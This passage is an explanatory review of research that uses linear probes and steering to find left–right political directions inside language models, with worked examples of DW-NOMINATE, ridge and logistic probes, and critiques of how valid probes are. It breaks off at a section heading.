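# Political ideology inside language models: internal representations and the steering of stance

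## What a language model's activations are and how political positions are scored

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train these models on huge collections of writing, much of it political, and people now ask the chat assistants built from them about abortion, taxes and elections. Some researchers study a model's politics by giving it survey questions and scoring its answers. Others look for political information in the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes, then test whether changing those numbers changes what it writes. This second approach is recent, and Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, believed their study was the first to ask whether a model represents political perspectives along a straight line.

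A model's expressed stance is the political position its output takes. Its represented ideology is the information about anyone's political positions that researchers can read from the model's internal numbers. A model that can write a convincing speech for a senator of either party presumably represents both senators' politics somewhere in those numbers, whatever it answers when a user asks for its own opinion.

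### Tokens, layers and activations

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three open models that Kim and colleagues examined, has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

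Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier tokens and bring it to the current one. In "Senator Warren said that she", a head can carry information about Warren forward to the word "she". The rest comes from a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each token separately. With r for the residual stream and a subscript for the layer, leaving out some rescaling steps:

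r₂ = r₁ + heads₂ + MLP₂(r₁ + heads₂)

and so on up the stack. After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream, number by number, with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more probable that token becomes as the next one. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer while it processes a piece of text. The word can refer to the residual stream or to the output of a single attention head, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no settled rule about which to examine. They chose the heads. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so there were 1,024 vectors to examine.

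### A concept as a direction

Imagine an activation with only three numbers in it (real ones run from about a hundred to several thousand). It marks a point in space, and a direction is a line through that space. Take the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Suppose that a text in favour of gun control produces the activation a = (−2, 5, −1) and a text against it produces b = (1, 5, 2). To project each one onto d, multiply the matching numbers and add:

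a · d = (−2 × 0.6) + (5 × 0) + (−1 × 0.8) = −2.0

b · d = (1 × 0.6) + (5 × 0) + (2 × 0.8) = 2.2

If texts from the left regularly score low and texts from the right regularly score high, then d serves as a left–right direction. The sign is arbitrary, since reversing d would give texts from the left the high scores. The 5 in the middle is the same for both texts and might reflect their shared topic, guns. It doesn't affect the score because d is zero there. In this way, one activation can hold many kinds of information at once, each readable along its own direction.

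The idea that models store concepts like this is a hypothesis, and people often state it loosely. Kim and colleagues use a practical definition, in which a concept is linear if a simple linear model can predict it accurately from activations and a more flexible model does no better. As an example, they cite earlier research in which linear models predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name.

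Such a linear model, trained to predict a label such as party or longitude from activations, is called a linear probe, and its fitted weights give the direction. Steering means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. In the toy example, adding 3 × d to a gives (−0.2, 5, 1.4), which raises the score from −2.0 to 1.0. The multiplier, here 3, is called the steering strength and written alpha. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction, which would turn a into (−0.8, 5, 0.6) and bring its score to zero. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning is later training, partly on people's ratings of the model's answers, that makes a base model follow requests and behave as an assistant.

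### Scoring lawmakers by their votes

A probe needs labels to learn from. For American politicians the standard label is DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. The procedure takes a table with a row for each lawmaker, a column for each recorded vote, and a yea or nay in each cell. It does not use the content of the bills. *About the project*, a page on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, compares the output to a road map on which lawmakers with similar voting records are close together.

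The arithmetic is easiest to follow in W-NOMINATE, a sibling method that Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, set out in full. Each lawmaker has a position on the map, the ideal point. Each vote has two positions, one for the policy that follows from a yea and one for the policy that follows from a nay. In one dimension, a lawmaker at distance D from the yea position gets from it a utility of

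u(yea) = β × exp(−w²D²/2)

and the nay position gives u(nay) by the same formula with its own distance. The weight w sets how much a dimension counts, and β sets how far position outweighs chance. Then

P(yea) = exp(u(yea)) / [exp(u(yea)) + exp(u(nay))]

If a bill's yea position is −0.3 and its nay position is 0.4, a lawmaker at −0.5 is 0.2 from yea and 0.9 from nay. With the software's starting values, β = 15 and w = 0.5, the lawmaker's utility is 14.93 for yea and 13.56 for nay, which gives about an 80 per cent chance of a yea vote. For a lawmaker at 0.5, the chance is about 24 per cent.

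The positions of the lawmakers and bills are unknown at the start, so the program estimates them in rounds. It holds the lawmakers' positions fixed and finds the bill positions that make the actual votes most probable, then holds the bill positions fixed and re-estimates the lawmakers' positions, then adjusts β and the weights. It stops when the estimates correlate at 0.99 or better with those of the previous round. The votes don't show which end of the scale is the right, so the user has to name a lawmaker who must get a positive score, by custom a conservative. W-NOMINATE scores from different Congresses are not directly comparable, as Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* warns. DW-NOMINATE (the D is for "dynamic") uses a member's entire voting history and scales all Congresses together.

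The method can fit more than one dimension. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, interpret the first as government intervention in the economy for most of American history, and as liberal versus conservative in the modern era. The second captured the conflict between North and South over slavery and later, from the late 1930s to the mid-1970s, civil rights for African Americans. Adding it improves the fit for the Senate of 1967–69, where W-NOMINATE classifies 80.45 per cent of votes correctly with one dimension and 84.28 per cent with two. Carroll and colleagues judge that the second dimension stopped mattering after 1980. By the time they wrote, Congress was close to one-dimensional, with 90 per cent or more of votes classified correctly. It was therefore reasonable for Kim and colleagues to use only the first dimension to label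 the 552 people they counted in the Congress of 2019–21, including the president, but this label is specific to one country in an unusually polarised period.

A party label assigns a lawmaker to a category, while the score gives a position on a line. The data files keep the two in separate columns, with code 100 for a Democrat and 200 for a Republican. Joe Manchin and Elizabeth Warren therefore shared a party code in 2019 although they voted very differently. At a coarse level, though, party and score now nearly coincide. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, scaled votes from 2007 onwards and found Democrats and Republicans almost completely separated on the first dimension. A probe that had learned only party would therefore put lawmakers in roughly the right order.

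The score is also based on votes, which don't always reflect a legislator's beliefs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is generally considered to be on the left wing of her party, but she scores only −0.245 in Voteview's table for the same 2019–21 Congress, making her the 41st most liberal of 56 new Democrats. A handful of protest votes caused this. On one spending bill she was the only Democrat to vote nay, which had a probability of under 2 per cent under the fitted model. The method can't distinguish protest votes from conservative ones, so they shift her score towards the centre.

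Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, measured the effect in the following Congress. A standard scaling model related to NOMINATE ranked the six members of the "Squad", the group of outspoken progressives that includes Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. Once the model allowed for protest votes, they held six of the seven most liberal positions. The correction is smaller for NOMINATE itself, and few other members move much. Still, a probe that placed Ocasio-Cortez on the far left would score lower for doing so under the usual labels.

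### Scoring news outlets

Companies that rate the political bias of news outlets rely on panels of readers, since outlets have no voting records to score. Ad Fontes Media, which publishes the Media Bias Chart, has at least three analysts rate each article or episode, with equal numbers from the left, the centre and the right. The company's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias scale from −42 to +42, based on the positions of current US elected officials. Analysts consider which positions an article advocates, how it characterises opponents, and what it selects or leaves out. An outlet's score is a weighted average in which unreliable and heavily biased items count for more, but the company keeps the formula private. Neutral outlets can score near zero, but so can outlets that balance far-left against far-right arguments, promote centrism,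 or have no political content.

AllSides sorts outlets into Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right, and adds a number from −6 to +6. Center runs from −0.99 to +0.99, while Left begins at −3 and Right at +3. In one of its methods, six reviewers drawn from left, centre and right judge 15 headlines and 7 full articles from an outlet's homepage. The number addresses a weakness that AllSides itself acknowledged, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2021), which is that five categories leave no room for gradation.

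Kim and colleagues tested whether probes trained on lawmakers also work on news outlets, using Ad Fontes scores for 400 outlets rescaled to DW-NOMINATE's range of −1 to 1. They describe the Ad Fontes scale as having five points from "Left" to "Right", which sounds more like the AllSides scale. Although the two scores share a range, DW-NOMINATE is based on lawmakers' own votes, while Ad Fontes scores are other people's opinions of an outlet's content.

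### The left lean of chat models

Much of the interest in political directions comes from tests of how models answer political questions, and most of those tests find left-of-centre answers. Aldahoul and colleagues ran one of the broadest, on 43 models, including recent ones such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They gave the models bills that Congress had voted on, Supreme Court cases, and 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans, and placed the models' answers on the same scales as the humans' answers.

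How far left the models appear depends on whom they are compared with. Compared with members of Congress, they spread across the gap between the parties on the first dimension. Compared with voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative ones were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Individual positions varied widely around these averages. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. In the three model families where Aldahoul and colleagues could compare versions, the base models mostly sat near the centre and the instruction-tuned ones near strong Democrats.

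Critics object that these tests usually force a choice ("Support" or "Oppose", in a single word), so a model that would decline to take sides in an ordinary conversation is still assigned a position. Kim and colleagues cite studies, including one by Röttger and others in 2024, which suggest that multiple-choice questions can miss slants that appear only in open-ended answers. Another worry is that some answers have no political content. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose the first option on every item.

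They responded by changing the verb in the prompt, dropping the instruction to pretend to be a voter, or asking the model to answer "as an LLM". They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The first two changes gave about 0.7 on average, and the last gave a little over 0.6. Those averages cover the 33 models that took a stance on at least half the items under every wording. Several others mostly refused when asked to answer as an LLM. So the lean does not depend on a particular phrase. The checks do less to answer the objection about format, because the reworded questions still ask the model to pick a side.

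Stronger changes to the prompt shift models' stances more. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 issues, mostly from outside the United States, and varied the prompt with counter-arguments, reversed questions and other languages. The stance stayed the same under every variation in 118 of the 216 pairs of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. The paper also cites an argument by Lunardi and others that a model whose answers change with the wording may not understand the question, in which case its answers are poor evidence of bias.

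Some of the lean remains when models aren't forced to choose an answer. Kim and colleagues had three models write short statements on nine policy issues, and without steering all three averaged on the liberal side of a seven-point scale. This evidence is limited because the models are small and several years old, and another language model did most of the rating, though it agreed closely with a politically balanced group of ten people. The prompt also supplied the words "I believe that", which is itself a way of requiring a stance. On balance the lean looks real, but its size depends largely on the question format and the comparison group. None of these tests examines a model's internals. Aldahoul and colleagues define ideology as a pattern of expressed positions and explicitly make no claim about internal states.

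## Finding a left–right direction with linear probes

Kim, Evans and Schein looked for a left–right direction inside Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, three open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They gave each model a prompt about one politician at a time, recorded the activations, and tested whether a weighted sum of those activations could reproduce the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran a similar search on a newer model, using politicians' tweets instead of their names.

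### Probing with lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues asked the model to generate a statement by each of 552 people, describing each as "a politician in the United States", and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Only the name changes between prompts, so any political information that differs between the activations must come from what the model learned about that name in training. The researchers recorded the output of all 1,024 attention heads, each a list of 128 numbers, and fitted a separate probe to each head.

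Take a single head, and write xᵢ for its activation on lawmaker i and yᵢ for that lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score. The probe's prediction is θ · xᵢ, where θ is a list of 128 weights. Ridge regression chooses the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first part adds up the squared prediction errors over all the lawmakers. The second part is the sum of the squared weights times a penalty λ, which discourages large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 128 weights and only a few hundred examples can fit chance patterns in the sample. Kim and colleagues tried seven values of λ and chose 1. In Llama, the best head scored 0.818 with no penalty and 0.854 with λ = 1, so the penalty helped but wasn't needed for a high score. The fitted θ is the left–right direction for that head.

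To test a probe on lawmakers it had not been fitted to, they split the list at random into halves of 276, fitted on one half, predicted the other, and then swapped. Their measure of success was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the probe puts the lawmakers in exactly the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if the order is reversed. Without ties, the formula is

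ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of people and d is the difference between a person's two ranks. Suppose the true order from left to right is Warren, Manchin, Collins, Paul, and the probe swaps the middle two. Then two people are off by one rank each, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama (layer 15, head 18), 0.846 in Mistral (layer 16, head 3) and 0.861 in Vicuna (layer 24, head 8). In a ranking of 276 people, 0.854 corresponds to a typical error of about 43 places. These results are slightly inflated because each is the best of 1,024 attempts, but the same search on randomly shuffled scores found nothing much above 0.15.

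Information about a politician's position is spread widely across the network, and many heads did nearly as well as the best one. The tenth-best head in Llama scored 0.837. Kim and colleagues therefore also averaged the predictions of the strongest heads, and with 32 heads the correlation rose to 0.87 for Llama, 0.864 for Mistral and 0.885 for Vicuna. Averaging eight heads worked about as well as averaging 32, and averaging 512, half of Llama's total, still gave 0.848.

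These correlations need a baseline above zero, because the two parties barely overlap on DW-NOMINATE. If the parties were equal in size and didn't overlap at all, scoring every Democrat −1 and every Republican 1 would give a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. The correlation over all lawmakers therefore doesn't by itself show that a probe orders members correctly within a party.

### Where the signal sits, and whether it is linear

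Kim and colleagues place the signal in the middle of the network. In roughly layers 10 to 20 of the 32, many or most heads reached correlations of around 0.8. Their lists of the ten best heads support this for Llama, where nine of the ten are in layers 14 to 18, and for Mistral, where eight are in layers 11 to 18. The description fits Vicuna less well, since five of its ten best heads, including the top one, are beyond layer 20.

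Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna share four of their ten best heads, down to the same layer and position, though the paper doesn't discuss this overlap. Two random lists of ten out of 1,024 would rarely share even one. Both models are built from Llama 2 with different chat training, and the most likely explanation is that these heads already carried political information before that training. Because two of the three models share this origin, the three are not independent tests. The closest thing to another independent test is a small check on Google's Gemma-2-2b, where Kim and colleagues again found the signal in the middle layers.

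Their definition of a linear concept also requires that a more flexible probe does no better. So they fitted a small neural network to each head:

ŷ = A · ReLU(Bx + b) + a

Here B and A are tables of weights, b and a are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the probe can fit curved relationships that a linear one can't. The best nonlinear probe scored 0.855 in Llama, against 0.854 for the best linear one. The corresponding scores were 0.872 against 0.861 in Vicuna and 0.838 against 0.846 in Mistral.

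This is reasonable evidence that a linear probe is enough to recover the scores, but weaker evidence that the model's representation is linear. A flexible probe has many more weights to fit, so 276 training examples may be too few for it to find a curved pattern, even if one exists.

### Testing the probes on news outlets and foreign parties

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data probably contained them. A probe could then succeed because the model had memorised a table of names and numbers. To test this, they applied the probes fitted to lawmakers, without retraining, to the 400 news outlets with Ad Fontes bias scores. They changed the prompt to a request for a statement from an American news source, and began the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that".

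The test on news outlets used the same 32 heads per model that had worked best on lawmakers. The Spearman correlation between the averaged predictions and the Ad Fontes scores was 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets cast no votes, so a memorised table of congressional scores can't explain these correlations. The probes must have detected something that politicians and outlets have in common.

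That common element might be a general representation of left and right, or it might be only an association with a political camp. People often write about Fox News and Republican politicians together, so a model trained on that writing could link both to the same camp without representing what either believes. The test can't distinguish these two possibilities. Spearman correlation also depends only on rank order, so it doesn't show that a score of 0.4 means the same for an outlet as for a senator.

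The Llama probes did less well outside the United States. Kim and colleagues applied them to 411 foreign political parties that the Manifesto Project, a research database, has placed on a left–right scale. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or even negative in some other countries. The four countries with high correlations are all English-speaking democracies whose politics American readers would find fairly familiar. Kim and colleagues conclude that a direction learned from Congress depends on the political setting.

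### Reading a text token by token

A probe can score any activation, including those that arise while a model is writing. Kim and colleagues had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion and applied a probe at every token. They coloured each token blue if it scored towards the liberal end and red if it scored towards the conservative end.

In the published examples, from Mistral's second-best head, an essay sets out two sides in turn. The text turns blue where it describes immigrants filling labour shortages and red where it describes fears about lost jobs. At least in these examples, the score follows the view the text is presenting at that moment, which may not be a view the model would endorse if asked.

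The examples are a selection, and the authors leave a systematic test for later work. They also had each model write 90 essays on nine divisive topics, without telling it to take a side, and averaged the readings from the 96 best heads. The mean was 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama and 0.048 for Vicuna, all slightly to the conservative side of zero. The readings varied about twice as much in Mistral as in the other two.

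This seems to contradict the same paper's finding that all three models wrote liberal-leaning statements when the prompt began "I believe that". The prompts were different, which may account for some of the gap. The probes' zero point is also doubtful, because the paper's formula has no constant term and the researchers fitted the probes at one position in one kind of prompt. Activations in ordinary essay text differ in many ways unrelated to politics, and any of these could shift every reading up or down by the same amount. The colours are therefore more trustworthy for comparing passages than for judging whether a text or a model is left or right of centre.

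### Probing with congressional tweets

Tam used a public dataset of 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with the author's party. She ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time. At each of the model's 32 layers, she took the residual stream at the tweet's last token, a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a probe on it to predict whether the author was a Republican or a Democrat.

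A label with two values calls for a different kind of probe. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the activation h and turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If w · h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the correct party gets a high probability as often as possible. Scaling w to length 1 gives the partisan direction, and projecting any activation onto this direction gives a partisan score.

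Tam measured the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Like Spearman correlation, AUC depends only on order, but it measures how consistently one group ranks above another, while Spearman measures how closely a whole list matches the right order.

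The AUC rose with depth:

| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| 5 to 13 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 14 onwards | above 0.92, rising to 0.945 |

Tam thinks the earliest layers capture little more than surface cues in the wording. From layer 14 on, the probes were accurate, and those trained on different portions of the tweets pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 or more (1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles).

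For her later experiments on changing the model's output, she chose layer 18, where the direction is already stable and enough layers remain for a change to take effect. The AUC there is 0.935 in cross-validation, in which each probe scores only tweets it was not trained on. She also reports 0.945 from projecting the tweets onto the learned direction, but she describes the cross-validated figure as more conservative, and it is the better one to quote.

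The two parties' average scores at layer 18 are also far apart. Tam reports a Cohen's d of 1.94, meaning the gap between the averages is 1.94 times the typical spread within a party. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a follow-up to her paper, Democratic tweets average −0.086 with a standard deviation of 0.073, and Republican tweets average 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097. The gap is therefore 0.166 and the typical spread about 0.086. The parties' scores still overlap, as one would expect when many congressional tweets are about holidays or local events.

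Llama performed much worse when Tam asked it to name the author's party, getting 64.4 per cent right. She takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes far more about partisanship than its answers show. This is plausible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. AUC gives credit for ranking an ambiguous tweet near the middle, while accuracy requires a choice on every tweet. The probe also learned from many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model got no examples. It would be fairer to compare the 64.4 per cent with the probe's accuracy on the same tweets, though the probe would still have the advantage of training.

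### Why the average difference does so much worse

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations for all the Republican tweets, do the same for the Democratic tweets, and take the difference between the two averages. At layer 18 this mean-difference direction reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers from this that the model represents partisanship along more than one dimension.

The gap has a more ordinary explanation, though. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and Republican tweets averaged one unit higher on both. Say that, among tweets from the same party, the first number varies little (a standard deviation of 0.5) and the second varies a lot (a standard deviation of 5), perhaps because it mostly reflects the tweet's topic. The mean-difference direction weights both numbers equally, so variation in the second hides most of the party difference. Cohen's d along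 this direction is about 0.4 and, if the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.61. A trained probe would learn to rely almost entirely on the first number, which has a d of 2 and an AUC of about 0.92.

Both directions in this example are single lines, and the trained one is better because it avoids the noise. Tam's trained probe is also a single direction, so the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 doesn't show that partisanship occupies several dimensions in Llama, though it may well do so.

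### How the two designs compare

Both studies use members of the US Congress to fit linear probes to the activations of instruction-tuned models of similar size, and both find that a single direction ranks held-out cases well. They measure represented ideology, not the position a model itself would take.

The two probes differ first in their input. Kim and colleagues' prompts contain a name and hardly any political content, so their probe depends on what the model associates with the person. Tam's probe works from the words of a tweet. Kim and colleagues' probe could fail on an obscure member whom the training data hardly mentions, and Tam's could fail on a well-known member's tweet about a football match.

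Tam's labels also differ because they record only party, so nothing in her training requires her direction to put moderate Democrats closer to the centre than progressive ones. She acknowledges that the direction is just whatever separates the two parties' tweets. Her reason for using tweets is that language models produce text, and a roll-call score contains no information about how partisans talk. That is a good reason to use tweets to study partisan language, but a weaker reason to use them to study policy positions.

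The third difference is that Kim and colleagues tested their probes only on lawmakers left out of training. Tam divided tweets into five groups and doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in the same group. Her hundreds of thousands of tweets came from a few hundred accounts, so a probe could have trained on tweets by most of the people it was tested on and learned their habits of phrasing, and some of the 0.935 might come from recognising individuals.

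The two studies recorded different parts of the network. A head's output is only one contribution to the running total in the residual stream. Once early and middle layers have written partisan information into that total, it can stay readable to the end even if later heads add nothing. The concentration that Kim and colleagues found in the middle layers is therefore compatible with the plateau that Tam found after layer 14. Tam says that the earlier work left open where the signal consolidates. That is a little unfair, as Kim and colleagues mapped it head by head, but only her measurement shows how much has accumulated by each layer.

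### Other models and larger ones

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) is the closest repetition on a newer model. They trained a probe on every attention head of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam used, with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best head, at layer 30 of 32, classified 90 per cent of texts correctly, and heads in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also exceeded 80 per cent. Gurgurov and colleagues consider this consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. It supports the claim that individual heads carry political information, but the best head is much closer to the output than the best ones in Llama 2 or Mistral. It's hard to say why, because the texts, the labels and the model all changed.

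Two other studies, using different methods, also found political information late in the network. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined layer 28 of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using political labels. On two topics, globalisation and the economy, texts from the left, the centre and the right fell roughly in order along one main direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for individual neurons, single units within a layer, that are tied to political stance. In four models of three to eight billion parameters, most of these neurons were in the topmost layers. A probe shows where information is readable, while a search for neurons may pick out the units that turn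 it into words, so the different locations aren't necessarily in conflict. However, the finding that political information is in the middle layers applies only to one kind of measurement.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, ran a broader study using eight open models and about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements instead of names. They compared logistic probes with two methods based on differences between paired statements, and report that the resulting directions also classified kinds of statements not used in training. They criticize Kim and colleagues' design for reducing politics to a single left–right axis.

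None of the lawmaker or tweet probes has used a model with more than eight billion parameters. Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger models. Tam expects the partisan structure to exist in larger models too and thinks the open question is how it is distributed, but she tested only one model. Outside researchers can't probe closed commercial systems because the companies don't release the activations.

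The best evidence on bigger models is indirect. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied eight instruction-tuned models from 4 to 70 billion parameters. They built a liberal–conservative axis by averaging the differences in activations between ten pairs of opposed words, and did the same for 32 other contrasts such as good–bad. Then they instructed each model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The instruction changed how the axes lined up with one another, and the changes were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models at three-quarters of the network's depth. So the 70-billion-parameter model organises political concepts much as the smaller ones do, but the study didn't test whether a probe could rank lawmakers in it.

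The study also gives some reason to doubt that the direction is fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the liberal end of the political axis pointed towards "good" under the liberal instruction (a cosine similarity of 0.39) and away from it under the conservative one (−0.47). With no instruction, the political and good–bad axes were almost unrelated. The change appeared only in the second half of the network. A probe fitted in one context might therefore give misleading readings in another, especially in later layers. Kim and colleagues' probes have some protection against this, because their prompts had the model speak as 552 different politicians and a single direction still ranked them. Tam's probes lack this protection, because the tweets involved no such change of role.

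## Whether a probe measures ideology, party or vocabulary

The probes described so far put lawmakers, tweets and news outlets in roughly the right political order. They may be picking up information about political positions in the activations. But they may also have so many adjustable weights that they could fit almost any labels, or they may be picking up something that merely accompanies the labels, such as party membership, a writer's favourite phrases or the subject of a text. A probe is a valid measure of ideology only if its scores follow political positions rather than one of these stand-ins.

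In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's score can be judged high or low only by comparison. Some researchers compare a probe with a rule that always guesses the most common label, others with a probe trained on simpler word representations, and others with a probe trained on a copy of the model with random weights. A probe can recover a good deal even from random weights, so a score well above chance may owe little to what the model learned. Belinkov also warns that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires experiments that change the activations.

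### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all). They also made a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might get tag 7 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

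A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, the neural network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary.

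Hewitt and Liang made the neural network probe more selective by shrinking it, penalising large weights or giving it fewer training sentences. They also found that the best layer depends on the measure. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). This is a reason to be cautious about claims of where a model stores political information, since researchers usually locate it by comparing raw probe scores across layers.

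*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has one tag in the control task. The best solution is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor imitation of a language problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. Random tags may be easy to learn from a representation that clearly encodes each word's identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, still presents control tasks as the baseline for a probe.

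Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Whether they suit political probes depends on the data. A word like "cat" appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can score well on a control task by memorising the word's random tag. But each lawmaker in the study by Kim and colleagues appears only once, in either the training half or the test half, so memorising a shuffled score for Elizabeth Warren doesn't help the probe predict the scores of lawmakers in the other half.

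Tam's tweets are closer to Hewitt and Liang's case, because the same few hundred accounts probably appear in all five of her groups. A proper control, which Tam does not report, would assign each account a random party, give all its tweets that label and retrain the probe. If the probe still scored well above 0.5 on held-out tweets, it would have learned to recognise authors.

### The checks with altered scores

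Kim and colleagues had a related worry that a model's attention heads might together hold enough information for linear probes to predict any systematic label. They refitted the probes after shuffling the DW-NOMINATE scores among the lawmakers, after replacing each score y with sin(10y), and after replacing each score with its cube. They measured success by Spearman correlation and by R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. The first two columns of figures below give the range across their three models, and the last is a calculation for an imaginary probe that detects only party.

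| Labels | Spearman | R² | R² of a party-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.846 to 0.861 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled scores | 0.140 to 0.156 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 |
| sin(10y) | 0.534 to 0.558 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| y³ | 0.841 to 0.860 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.55 |

The calculation assumes that each party's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, centered on −0.45 for Democrats and 0.45 for Republicans. This roughly matches recent Congresses.

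The result for shuffled scores is about what chance would produce. If a head's activations are unrelated to the labels, its correlation over 276 people has a standard deviation of about 0.06, or 0.043 once the researchers average the two halves. The largest of 1,024 such correlations is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.14. Chance could therefore easily produce a weak correlation, but it can't explain one of 0.85.

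Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real*, examined the same problem in a small model. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Only 129 of the 512 most active features had a credible link to whether a film review was positive, after a correction designed to keep false discoveries to about 10 per cent.

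The sine function rises and falls about three times between −1 and 1, so lawmakers with similar scores can get very different labels. The probes did much worse on these labels, as expected if the activations reflect the score itself. But 0.55 is still far above 0.15, and party probably explains much of the difference. A Democrat at −0.45 gets sin(−4.5), which is 0.98, and a Republican at 0.45 gets −0.98. Democrats tend to get positive labels and Republicans negative ones, so a probe that detects only party can partly predict the labels.

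Cubing the lawmakers' scores keeps them in the same order, so the Spearman correlation barely moved, but it changes the spacing between them. For example, 0.8 is twice 0.4, but 0.8 cubed is eight times 0.4 cubed. R² fell by about 0.2, which suggests that the activations fit the original spacing better than the distorted one. But the party-only probe's R² fell even more, because cubing widens the spread within each party relative to the gap between the parties.

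These checks show convincingly that the probes can't fit just any label. But the checks can't separate ideology from party, because a probe that detected only party would produce much the same pattern.

### How far party alone gets

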